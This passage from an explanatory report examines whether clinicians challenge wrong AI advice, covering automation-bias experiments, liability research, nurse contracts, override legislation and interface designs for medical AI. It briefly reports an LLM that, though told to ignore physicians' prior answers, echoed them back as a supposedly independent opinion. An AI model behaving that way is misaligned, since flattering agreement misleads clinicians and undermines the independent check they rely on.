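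This cannot be the whole explanation, because the second experiment removed that difference. The drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Yet 118 physicians gave it to 78% of the supposedly sensitive patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness for the two groups at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct rating was zero. They may have noticed the patients who took the drug and recovered, about 16 in the first group and 8 in the second, and paid too little attention to those who recovered without it.

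In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their views of this AI's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug. Members of the public had behaved the same way in an earlier version, in which they were not told that the classification came from an AI. This suggests that a plausible label from any source might have misled the physicians, as Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would expect. Vinas and colleagues also point out that doctors in practice know far more about their patients, and that participants may have assumed somebody had already validated the classification.

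### Whether colleagues catch what one person misses

Nearly all of these participants worked alone. A team will catch more errors than one person, but how many more depends on whether its members tend to miss the same ones. If each person independently accepts half of an AI's wrong recommendations, two colleagues will both accept 25% of them and four colleagues will all accept about 6%.

Suppose instead that half of the errors are convincing enough to fool 90% of staff, while the rest fool only 10%. Each person still accepts half of the errors, but two colleagues now both accept 41% of them, and all four accept 33%. *Do as AI say* found signs of this clustering. Wrong advice did the most damage in cases that exploited known weaknesses in reading X-rays, such as abnormalities hidden behind the heart or at the top of a lung. In aviation, where researchers first described automation bias, a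 second pilot likewise offers little protection against a mistake that looks right to both pilots.

Teams have an advantage when one member knows something the others do not, as the night nurse does. But if nobody else heard the man's confused remark, she has to report it, and somebody has to listen, for the team to catch the error.

Some staff think their colleagues rely too much on AI. One person interviewed for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, a study of cancer care, said some reviewers "just buy the AI's decision instead of trusting their own assessment". Only a few interviewees reported anything like this.

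#### Stopping unsafe advice in intensive care

The most encouraging results come from *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 38 intensive care physicians worked in a realistic mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, they prescribed doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommended doses and could revise their own. Finally, they said whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

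Four of the recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract reports that clinicians rejected 92% of the unsafe recommendations, but this figure includes cases where they asked for a senior or second opinion without stopping the recommendation. The 92% figure is the better measure here because asking for a second opinion counts as intervening. However, many of these requests probably had little to do with the AI, since physicians wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any AI advice and in 57% after unsafe advice.

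Junior physicians asked for help more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). They stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations themselves (79% against 83%), though these figures are inconsistent with the overall rate of 83%. When requests for help are included, juniors intervened against 94% of unsafe recommendations and seniors against 91%, which is not a significant difference. Inexperience therefore did not leave patients less protected, provided a senior colleague was available and gave the right answer.

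These physicians may have done much better than the radiologists who read mammograms because the unsafe doses were extreme, whereas a wrong mammogram category can look reasonable. The physicians had also committed to a dose before they saw the AI's, faced no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the system on patients in real time. The researchers also asked them directly whether they would stop the recommendation, a question nobody asks a nurse who reads an entry during a night shift.

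Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the physicians, who looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe. They did not look more at its explanations, the chart or the monitor. They seem to have recognised the bad advice by comparing it with what they already thought. That works for doses, because an intensive care physician already has an opinion on them, but it would not help a doctor who had formed no view of the man's capacity before she read the entry.

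In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both juniors, switched from stopping the unsafe recommendation to accepting it. With so few participants, the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to about 18%. Nobody switched in the other direction, but only a few physicians had initially accepted the unsafe advice. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a nurse can persuade a doctor to abandon an AI's bad advice, which is what the night nurse would have to do.

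#### Speaking up with an AI on the team

In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) studied 180 intensive care physicians and nurses at a Swiss hospital, in 45 teams of four, as they treated a simulated patient with a life-threatening condition. The AI was a ventilator that adjusts itself to the patient's breathing, and every participant had used it for at least six months. Observers watched the recordings and noted each time someone sought information from the ventilator or a colleague, proposed a new explanation of the patient's condition, or spoke up to contradict what others were saying or doing.

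The researchers then examined what people did immediately after seeking information. They calculated a z-value for each sequence to test whether it occurred more or less often than expected by chance. Values above 1.96 or below −1.96 are statistically significant.

| What happened next | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
| Spoke up after consulting the AI | 5.09 | 0.87 |
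| Spoke up after consulting a colleague | −2.06 | −1.92 |
| Proposed a new explanation after consulting the AI | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Proposed a new explanation after consulting a colleague | −2.68 | −3.03 |

The teams that treated the patient better differed from the other teams in when people spoke up, but not in how often they did so overall. In the better teams, people were much more likely than chance to speak up straight after consulting the ventilator, which was not the case in the other teams. After consulting a colleague, people in both groups tended to speak up less often than chance would predict, although the result for the lower-performing teams just missed statistical significance.

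Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people feel safer raising a doubt when they can attribute it to a machine, because they are less likely to be blamed or lose face. Part of the difference may instead arise because the analysis counted only the next action, and a question to a colleague tends to start an exchange that can include more questions before anyone disagrees. The study was observational, so it cannot show that consulting the AI caused anyone to speak up, or that speaking up made the teams perform better.

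Observers recorded who spoke to whom, but the paper does not report whether nurses or junior doctors used the ventilator's information to contradict their seniors. That would be the most useful result for a hospital worried that rank discourages staff from disagreeing.

These participants were using an AI's information to challenge people, not challenging the AI. If the AI had recorded that the man was probably confused, the night nurse could cite it to the consultant. But when the AI has judged his refusal valid, the colleague who wants to withhold the tube can cite it against her. An AI might therefore make team members more willing to contradict each other while making its own mistakes harder to contradict. Bienefeld and colleagues did not test this, since the ventilator gave no wrong advice.

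### From diagnostic errors to ethical ones

How far these results apply to ethical verdicts depends on which part of the verdict is wrong. "Refusal valid" combines a clinical claim, that the man had capacity, with an ethical one, that staff should respect a competent patient's refusal. Hardly anyone on his team would dispute the ethical claim, so if the entry is wrong, it is because somebody misjudged his delirium. Staff can miss that error much as they miss a misread X-ray, so the diagnostic experiments are fairly direct evidence for verdicts of this kind.

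These studies are weaker evidence about cases where the values themselves are in dispute, such as whether a few more weeks of life justify a painful treatment, because these cases have no agreed answer. But AI advice can mislead clinicians even about things they can't measure directly. Autism, for example, has no blood test or scan that settles the diagnosis. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one.

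Festor and colleagues faced a related problem, because nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient with sepsis. Physicians in the study prescribed widely different doses before they saw any advice. The researchers therefore defined unsafe recommendations as extreme doses that most clinicians would consider inappropriate, and independent specialists checked them. The high rate of intervention shows that clinicians can recognise gross errors without agreeing on the right answer. They would probably also object if an AI advised stopping treatment for a recovering patient who wanted to live. The entry about the man is more dangerous because a sensible colleague might say the same thing.

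Whether advice is labelled as coming from an AI or a person makes little difference to what people privately conclude. Physicians reading X-rays, members of the public judging the trolley problem and participants in Landes and colleagues' everyday dilemmas all responded similarly to the same advice from either source, and it would be surprising if doctors reading an ethical verdict were very different. But the difference that matters to patients is in how clinicians act in front of colleagues, and none of the diagnostic experiments compared whether they objected aloud to the same wrong advice from a human and from an AI. Private judgements can be a poor guide to this, since Venerina and colleagues' participants hid their disagreement from people but not from an AI.

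The protection that comes with experience is less certain to carry over to ethical judgements. A senior radiologist has often learned from later scans and biopsies which of her readings were wrong, but a senior consultant may have made hundreds of decisions about refusals of treatment without finding out which were mistaken. He may be more confident than his juniors without being any better at spotting a bad verdict. But he may also have talked to many more families, and practice at asking the right questions could help him even without that feedback.

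The lack of a later result also affects how staff come to trust an AI. The nurses in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment accepted half of the wrong recommendations even though they got feedback after every case, and ethical verdicts seldom come with any feedback. If the man's team withholds the tube and he dies, his death does not show that the verdict was wrong, because he might have made a competent choice. His survival on a ventilator would not show that intubating him was right either. Staff who never see an AI proved wrong may come to trust it by default, or they may refuse to trust a system whose verdicts can never be confirmed. Nobody seems to have followed a clinical team for long enough to find out which is more common.

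Staff will get little feedback, and it will be lopsided. A patient whom the team wrongly intubated may recover and say that he meant his refusal, but a patient whose confused refusal was wrongly respected will usually have died. His daughter may complain, but the team can put this down to her never having accepted his decision. As in Vinas and colleagues' experiments, following the advice determines what evidence staff will see. An AI that made both mistakes equally often would gradually acquire a reputation for overriding patients, and staff would have little reason to doubt it when it advised respecting a refusal.

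## The view that hospital rules and liability decide who speaks

A nurse can think that an AI's verdict is wrong and still not challenge it, because objecting might get her into more trouble than keeping quiet. People who hold this view think a team's silence often has much more to do with expecting trouble than with trusting the AI. They think the hospital's rules and the law largely determine how much trouble staff expect.

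Suppose a nurse thinks only of her own position. Let p again be the probability that the verdict is wrong, R the trouble she expects if she challenges a right verdict, and S the trouble she expects if she stays silent about a wrong one. She will object when

p > R / (R + S).

In the earlier example, the night nurse put the chance of error at about 34%, well above the 10% threshold above which objecting would be best for the patient. But if she expects as much trouble for objecting when the AI is right as for staying quiet when it is wrong, her personal threshold is 50%, and she stays quiet. If R falls to half of S, her threshold drops to 33% and she speaks up, although she has learned nothing new about the man or the AI.

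Nurses seem to worry about being blamed whether they follow an AI or overrule it. Of 202 nurses who answered these questions in *Community Health Nurses' Knowledge and Perceptions of AI in Canada*, 77.7% were concerned about their accountability if an AI gave a wrong recommendation, and 73.8% if they dismissed a right one. These figures don't measure how much each worry would influence nurses on a ward.

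### Clinicians as liability sinks

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that clinicians may draw blame away from AI as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. Usually, an AI makes a recommendation, which a clinician accepts or replaces with her own decision. She did not design the software, cannot see how it reached its answer, and may not know that it is less accurate for some groups of patients. In its guidance, the National Health Service in England still requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision and warns that she may be legally accountable for it.

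In England and Wales, the clinician would probably carry the blame because she is the easiest person to sue. A patient who sues the developer has to find a defect in opaque software and prove that it caused the harm. The main product liability law dates from 1987 and does not seem to cover software supplied without hardware. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence. Her employer usually pays the damages, but only after a court finds her at fault. She can try to recover money from the developer, but the developer's contract may rule that out.

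Lawton and colleagues compare her to the driver of a partly automated car. In many Tesla collisions, the Autopilot system gave up control less than a second before the impact. No one could have taken over in time, but the driver would probably still be held legally responsible.

This is an argument about what courts would probably do, and the paper describes no case in which a court has done it to a clinician. The argument also explains silence only if contradicting the AI is riskier for clinicians than following it. Someone who expects to answer for an AI's mistakes has a good reason to scrutinise its advice, and Lawton and colleagues think many clinicians would switch it off.

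### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested whether AI affects how jurors judge a radiologist's liability. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes their experiment, in which members of the public acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in a patient's chest. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025) reports that 1,334 participants each answered one question, whether the radiologist had met their duty of care to the patient.

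When the brain-bleed case did not mention AI, 56% of participants sided against the radiologist. When an AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, which is not a significant difference. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist disagreed, 73% did. In the chest case, 79% sided against the radiologist when the AI had found the abnormality, compared with about 64% when the AI had missed it or there was no AI.

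Telling participants how often the AI made mistakes reduced the blame. Some participants who read that the AI had missed the bleed were also told that only 1% of its all-clear results were wrong, and 34% of this group sided against the radiologist. Participants were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had dismissed the AI's finding if they knew that half of its alarms were false. Bernstein attributes this to people assuming that AI is always right until they are told otherwise. That explanation fits the false-alarm result better than the 1% result, because the 1% figure describes a very reliable system. Participants who were told that figure may have thought that any sensible radiologist would have trusted the AI.

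A hospital would struggle to give jurors either figure for an AI's ethical verdicts. Nobody knows how often an AI is wrong about refusals of treatment, so a doctor who overrode the AI could not cite its record.

In a later experiment, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, some of the same researchers gave 282 people a version of the brain-bleed case in which the AI had correctly flagged the scan. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist looked both before and after. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the benefit came from evidence of having formed a separate opinion. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second look would also help when the AI misses the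 abnormality.

Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, thinks radiologists now have strong reasons to go along with the software: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He expects radiologists to order more follow-up tests as a result, at the patient's expense.

Neither experiment shows that liability produces an intervention gap, because neither included a radiologist who had ignored a human colleague. Participants might have judged that radiologist at least as harshly. The results explain why staff may hesitate to contradict an AI, but not why they would hesitate more than they would with a consultant.

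#### Rejecting advice about treatment

The man's case is closer to a treatment decision than to a missed abnormality. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge a doctor whose patient, a woman with ovarian cancer, came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The analysis covered 1,202 adults in the United States, 1,358 in Germany and 248 German physicians. The physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, not juries.

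| Who judged the doctor | Standard dose, as the AI advised | Standard dose, against the AI's advice | Unusual dose, as the AI advised | Unusual dose, against the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The paper gives the physicians' third rating as 60.07, presumably a misprint for 6.07.)

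US adults rated doctors 0.42 points higher when the AI supported their choice, whichever dose they gave. Among German physicians, the difference was significant only for the unusual dose, and among German adults only for the standard one. Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so even doctors who went against both the AI and normal practice seemed fairly reasonable to most people.

The US results closely match those in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, for which Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) ran the same experiment with 2,000 people. Tacconelli and colleagues collected their data in 2023 and 2024. They used invented cases because there have been too few real negligence cases involving medical AI.

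Respecting a refusal is normal practice. A doctor who intubated the man despite the entry "Refusal valid" would therefore appear to have rejected both the AI's advice and the usual standard of care, the combination rated lowest in all three groups. If the AI had told her to force a tube on a plainly competent patient, she could have refused with much less to fear. Liability thus puts the most pressure on staff to accept verdicts that look conventional. The verdict on this man looks conventional because it respects a refusal, even though his delirium makes it mistaken.

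### Nurses who doubted an alert

Nurses have described more immediate pressures than lawsuits. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, recalls an elderly woman arriving at the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI flagged possible sepsis, and the charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

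This is Hart's account. The hospital said it could not comment on a specific case, but that it regards AI as a tool to support its staff's judgement, not replace it. The alert may have been correct, since a patient can have sepsis and still be harmed by fluids. Hart resisted an order from a colleague, who had followed a protocol that turned a prediction into an instruction. His objection was justified, yet it came across at first as defiance. The formula above is therefore too optimistic in implying that only mistaken objections get people into trouble.

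Two other nurses in the article describe alerts that wasted their time. Melissa Beebe of UC Davis Health in California found the warnings from a wearable sensor too vague to act on, and felt that managers saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology. The hospital dropped the sensor after a pilot, saying it offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false alarms, but policy requires bedside staff to check each one. Kaiser replied that it tests its systems rigorously and that decisions remain with care teams.

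Epic has also disputed criticism of its widely used sepsis model, which independent evaluations found to be much less accurate than its marketing suggested. The company says studies in clinical settings found better outcomes for patients and that a newer version performs better.

Healthcare Brew reports a survey in which 48% of nurses said automated reports often did not match their own assessments, and 29% said they could not override the AI with their own judgement. Like the interviews, the survey relies on nurses' own accounts and does not establish how often the nurses were right. But it suggests that on some wards an AI's output stands even when staff are not persuaded by it, because the software or the policy gives them no way to reject it.

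### Protection for people who override an AI

Several unions have negotiated over AI in their latest contracts. About 10,500 nurses at the Montefiore and Mount Sinai hospitals in New York ratified contracts with AI protections in February 2026, after a strike (WTOP, 2026). A tentative deal at NewYork-Presbyterian included AI safeguards for the first time (Fortune, 2026). The union for more than 25,000 University of California nurses said its tentative contract also included AI safeguards (MyNewsLA). Before nurses at Munson Hospital in Michigan reached a tentative agreement in 2026, their union's president said they did not want technology to "replace nursing judgment" (Interlochen Public Radio, 2026).

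The word "safeguard" can mean very different things. Healthcare Brew reports that the 2024 contract at Mission Hospital in North Carolina prevents the hospital from using AI without the union's approval. That gives nurses influence over which systems the hospital adopts, but it would not help a nurse who doubts an approved system's output during a shift. She needs the right to reject the output and protection from punishment if she does.

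Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* in the U.S. Senate in October 2025. Markey told a Senate hearing that some nurses cannot override clinical software without permission, according to MeriTalk. The bill would prohibit retaliation against clinicians who override an AI, restrict the sharing of data that identifies them, and let them sue, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2997 (119th) Bill Overview*. Congress.wiki lists no progress since the bill was introduced.

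A California bill, AB 2575, deals with liability more directly. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, it would ban retaliation against workers who override the technology and against those who comply with it. It would also stop anyone who developed, modified or used an AI tool from escaping liability by arguing that a health worker should have overridden it. Clinicians could still be at fault under the bill, but their failure to object would no longer excuse a developer or hospital. The bill's author told Capitol Weekly that health workers are in a "double bind", because they get blamed if they follow a mistaken AI and risk retaliation if they override it.

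A ban on retaliation lowers R in the formula, which could make the night nurse object at 34% instead of waiting for 50%. But it restrains only her employer, and Congress.wiki warns that the record of a clinician's overrides could still come out in a malpractice case. The federal bill also protects professionals acting within the scope of their practice. Deciding whether to intubate is a doctor's job, so the bill might protect the doctor who rejects the entry more clearly than the nurse who tells her to reject it.

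### Careful or merely compliant

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people, which found that an AI was a poor scapegoat. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI or a human colleague. An audit found the pair responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not indicate which of them had made it. Participants divided the responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 put all of it on the employee.

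In the first experiment, participants imagined that they were the employee. They gave themselves 47.8 points of responsibility when their partner was an AI and 40.8 when it was a colleague. The difference was about 9 to 14 points in the later experiments, in the same direction. In the last experiment, some participants judged an employee called Jo instead of themselves. They gave Jo 64.1 points when Jo's partner was an AI and 55.1 when it was a colleague.

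Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to people seeing an AI as less free to choose what it does. In the experiment that tested this, this perception accounted for a little under half of the difference. How much of a mind participants saw in their partner did not explain the difference, although other researchers have used this to explain reactions to AI.

These results support the liability-sink argument, because they suggest that ordinary people would blame the same people Lawton and colleagues expect the courts to blame. They count against the idea that staff stay silent because an AI's presence makes them feel less responsible. However, the participants only stated who was responsible for an imaginary loan. The researchers did not register their plans in advance or measure whether people who felt more responsible behaved differently.

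Whether expecting blame makes a clinician more careful probably depends on what she expects people to blame her for. If they will ask how she reached her decision, she has a reason to talk to the patient and write down what she finds. If they will ask only why she departed from the AI's advice, following it is safer for her, even when she suspects it is wrong. Mock jurors took both into account, judging radiologists more harshly for disagreeing with the AI but forgiving many who had looked at the scan before seeing its answer.

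The doctor who signs the order is in much the same position as the employee paired with an AI, because she can expect most of the blame and has the authority to act. Nyilasy and colleagues did not test a third person, such as the nurse who watches. If everyone expects the doctor to answer for the decision, the nurse has little to fear from staying silent, but a consultant can still reprimand her for a mistaken objection. If R is three times S for her, she will not object until she is 75% sure that the verdict is wrong. Making the doctor more liable would not lower that threshold, and it might give the nurse another reason to defer to the doctor.

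Fear does not always make nurses compliant, though. In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, the nurses who were most resistant to the AI also felt least safe voicing concerns in their team. The survey cannot show which came first. Nurses in such teams may dismiss alerts on their own screens without telling anyone, and so act on their doubts without an argument. The night nurse does not have that option, because she has to involve a doctor to act on her doubts about the tube.

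### The man with sepsis

Three members of staff could object to the entry in the man's record, and each would risk something different.

| Who could object | If they object and the refusal was valid | If they stay silent and it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor on call | May have intubated a competent man against his will, contrary to the record | Has let him die on the strength of an entry she could have checked |
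| Night nurse | A reprimand, or a reputation for being difficult | Little formal blame, but she has to live with it |
| Consultant | Has overruled a system that his own hospital approved | Has to explain why he left the decision to software |

The man's daughter can also object, without risking a job. If she tells staff that he would want the tube, they all take a greater risk by staying silent, since she may later sue and can describe what she told them.

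If the consultant wrote the entry, the doctor on call can ring him, and he will share the blame if he is wrong. If an AI wrote it, the doctor on call is the first person to act on it who could lose a licence. By the liability-sink argument, she should be more willing to challenge the AI than the consultant, which would make the gap negative for her. The difference may be small for the nurse, because in either case she has to tell a doctor that the plan is wrong.

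Putting the AI's opinion in the patient's notes changes these risks. A doctor who reads the opinion on her phone and ignores it leaves little trace, but once it is in the notes, anyone reviewing the case can see that she went against it. Radiologists already face this. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep an AI's findings permanently with the images. If the man dies on a ventilator after weeks of treatment he may not have wanted, the entry will be the best evidence for either the family's lawyer or the hospital.

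The record can also protect someone who objects. If the doctor assesses the man's capacity and writes down her findings before she opens the AI's entry, she resembles the radiologist who looked at the scan twice. The nurse can write that the man mistook the ward for his old workplace, and a doctor who then follows the AI's entry will have to explain why she ignored the note. But the note will not get him the tube if nobody reads it until morning, so the nurse still has to call.

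## Team designs and oversight rules that keep people able to intervene

A hospital that wants staff to challenge an AI's ethical verdicts has to decide what the AI shows them and when, and who can overrule it. Researchers have rarely compared these arrangements on decisions where values conflict. The closest test used lay people in a simulated pandemic.

### Three ways to share triage with an AI

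*Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, in February 2021, when the Dutch feared they would run out of intensive care beds. In it, 21 people with no medical background played a hospital physician. In each round, they had three intensive care beds and six ward beds for 16 patients, and sent the rest home. They followed a simplified version of the official Dutch guidelines and relied on their own values where the guidelines gave no clear answer.

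Participants first triaged alone, then worked with an AI in three arrangements, in random order. In one, the AI gave statistics about other patients and recommended where to send each new patient, but the participant decided. In another, the participant and the AI divided the patients between them. In the third, the AI triaged everyone, using the guidelines and the values the participant had stated beforehand.

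The researchers measured three kinds of control:

- Subjective control was how far participants felt in control, and how content they were afterwards with a random selection of the decisions.
- Normative control was the share of decisions that complied with the guidelines, in the opinion of a medical expert.
- Moral control was how well the decisions matched the participant's stated values, such as giving priority to younger patients.

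Participants also reported their moral load, the effort of weighing moral principles. It was lower when the AI triaged everyone than in any other round. They liked that arrangement least, and several told the experimenter they felt less involved. Yet their sense of control did not differly significantly between rounds, though the analysis covered only 19 people and could have missed a real difference. If clinicians react the same way, they may tell a hospital that they still feel in control even after the AI has taken over.

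Overall, 54% of decisions complied with the guidelines. Compliance was highest when participants and the AI divided the patients, and next highest when the AI advised. When the AI triaged every patient, compliance was not significantly better than when participants worked alone, and fewer simulated patients survived than in the other two AI arrangements.

These results favour designs in which people keep making decisions, but they partly reflect the quality of the software. Participants could not change the AI's decisions in the third arrangement, so a better algorithm might have done as well as the shared teams. The expert also judged each patient separately, whereas a participant who kept a bed free for someone sicker may have broken the guidelines for one patient to follow them better for the group.

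The measure of moral control probably could not have detected moral control even if participants had it. On a scale from −1 to +1, average scores were close to zero in every round, and the score was −0.14 even when the AI was applying the participant's own stated values.

An earlier study from the same project, *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, tried the three arrangements with healthcare experts. According to Van den Bosch and colleagues, the experts tended to distance themselves from decisions the AI made, despite instructions to stay critical. Neither study compared the AI with a human partner, so neither measured the intervention gap. But the findings suggest that staff will be relieved to hand moral decisions to an AI, and that telling them to stay vigilant will not be enough.

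### How few options still count as a choice

Software can also limit what staff can choose. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility in *Don't blame me*. They asked 274 members of the public to oversee a delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. The screen listed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI left six, four, two or one of these actions available, depending on the participant's group. The available actions always included the right one in the first nine emergencies, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

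Participants with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than participants in the other groups. Those with two actions felt as responsible as those with six. Participants with one action also decided faster and made better decisions, as expected with an AI that was always right. Narrowing the choice to four or two actions did not improve decisions.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options as long as people keep a meaningful choice. They warn against "pseudo-choices", where a person can choose but can't prevent the harm. Participants in their study could always reject every action but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejection did nothing to save the drone.

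An ethical verdict could unintentionally create a pseudo-choice. Suppose the software for the man with sepsis offers "oxygen by mask" and "comfort care only". The doctor may feel fully responsible for choosing between them, but both options assume that his refusal was valid. She needs a third button labelled "reassess capacity". The drone experiment measured how responsible people felt, not whether they intervened more, so it cannot show that such a button would lead to more objections. It does suggest that a screen with only an "acknowledge" button is a bad idea.

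### Deciding before looking

Staff could record their own view before they see the AI's. Otherwise, a doctor who reads the entry "Refusal valid" may look only for signs that it is right. If the doctor has already written that the man seems confused, they can compare the entry with that note. The intensive care physicians who stopped most unsafe doses had first committed to a dose of their own.

A trial of diagnosis seems at first to count against this idea. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 physicians up to six written cases and an AI built on GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the other worked alone before consulting it. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first, 82% when they consulted it second, and 75% without it. The difference between the two orders was not significant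 overall, but physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

However, the AI scored about 87% on its own, so anything that made physicians follow it more closely was likely to raise their scores. Researchers have to include bad advice in the test to find out whether forming a view first protects people from it.

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other trauma staff 12 simulated cases of injured children. Participants decided, under time pressure, whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In half the cases, an AI gave recommendations at the end, when many participants had already chosen an answer. A quarter of these recommendations were wrong.

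In their figures, participants who had already chosen the right answer when a wrong recommendation appeared kept it in 29 of 31 instances. Those who had not yet answered chose correctly in six of 12. The numbers are small, and people may have answered early because the case was easier, but the pattern is consistent with the idea that committing to an answer early protects people from bad advice.

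Making a provisional decision before seeing the AI's recommendation also preserves bad judgements. In another 26 instances, participants had already chosen the wrong answer and kept it. Mastrianni and colleagues also cite research in which deciding first reduced people's acceptance of AI recommendations, both right and wrong. Hospitals therefore have most to gain from this measure where the AI is often wrong, or where nobody knows how often it is, as with ethical verdicts.

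The doctor should also keep her view from the AI until it has answered. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked how often the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 3% of cases when the AI went first and in 48% when it had already seen the physician's answers, even though it had been told to ignore them. A doctor who types "I think he has capacity, do you agree?" may therefore get her own opinion back and mistake it for a second opinion.

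Physicians took about a minute longer per case when they worked alone first, but the difference was not statistically significant. Properly assessing a delirious man's capacity takes more than a minute, but the doctor should still do it.

### Facts without a verdict

An AI could instead show staff what is in the record and leave the decision to them. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) recommend this for clinical AI in general in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*. Their team, which overlaps with the group that described clinicians as liability sinks, asked doctors in England's health service to hold mock consultations with actors. The decisions were whether to start a patient on insulin and whether to advise a caesarean section. The doctors used different versions of a simulated AI and generally preferred the one that displayed relevant facts and risk figures without making a recommendation.

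Clear-cut recommendations made some clinicians uneasy. One obstetric doctor complained that a recommendation "made it very black and white when it's not a black and white decision". Others doubted that the AI had accounted for a patient's anxiety or a traumatic earlier birth. Lawton and colleagues want AI tools to provide only information, not recommendations, until the law makes developers share liability for bad ones.

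Doctors can still feel some pressure when the software gives no recommendation, because they can infer a verdict from the figures on the screen. One diabetes doctor who disagreed with the output of the version without a recommendation described feeling guilty about possibly having missed something and been exposed.

It is also unclear whether facts alone improve decisions. In the trauma experiment, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with facts and recommendations as with no AI. With facts alone they were 1.26 times as high, which was not a significant improvement. The two displays did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that leaving out the recommendation makes decisions worse.

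Facts may matter more in the man's case than in those emergencies, because his team would be mistaken about a fact. A display reading "disoriented on three of last five checks" would give the doctor on call the fact she most needs. But the software has to select which facts to show. If it displays "refused intubation twice" and leaves out the disorientation, it will influence her as strongly as a verdict would, and she may be less likely to notice. Some of the trauma staff also worried about misleading summaries.

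Citing sources for a recommendation can make clinicians less likely to reject it when it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with an LLM that cited its sources. When they judged that at least one source supported the LLM's answer, they accepted more of its right answers (77% against 34%) but resisted fewer of its wrong ones (35% against 92%) than when they judged that none did. The physicians judged the support themselves, so some of the difference may come from the questions rather than the citations. Still, an entry that cited the hospital's consent policy could be very hard to dispute, even if the policy covered only patients with capacity and the man had none.

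### Warning lights and withheld verdicts

Designers can also warn staff when a particular answer looks doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six diagnostic cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw a nudge, a prompt meant to influence them without restricting their choice. It showed how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. It also gave each recommendation a score and a red, amber or green light, based on the average rating from three other LLMs.

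Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the nudge's two parts, a general accuracy figure and a traffic light, together, so it is unclear which made the difference.

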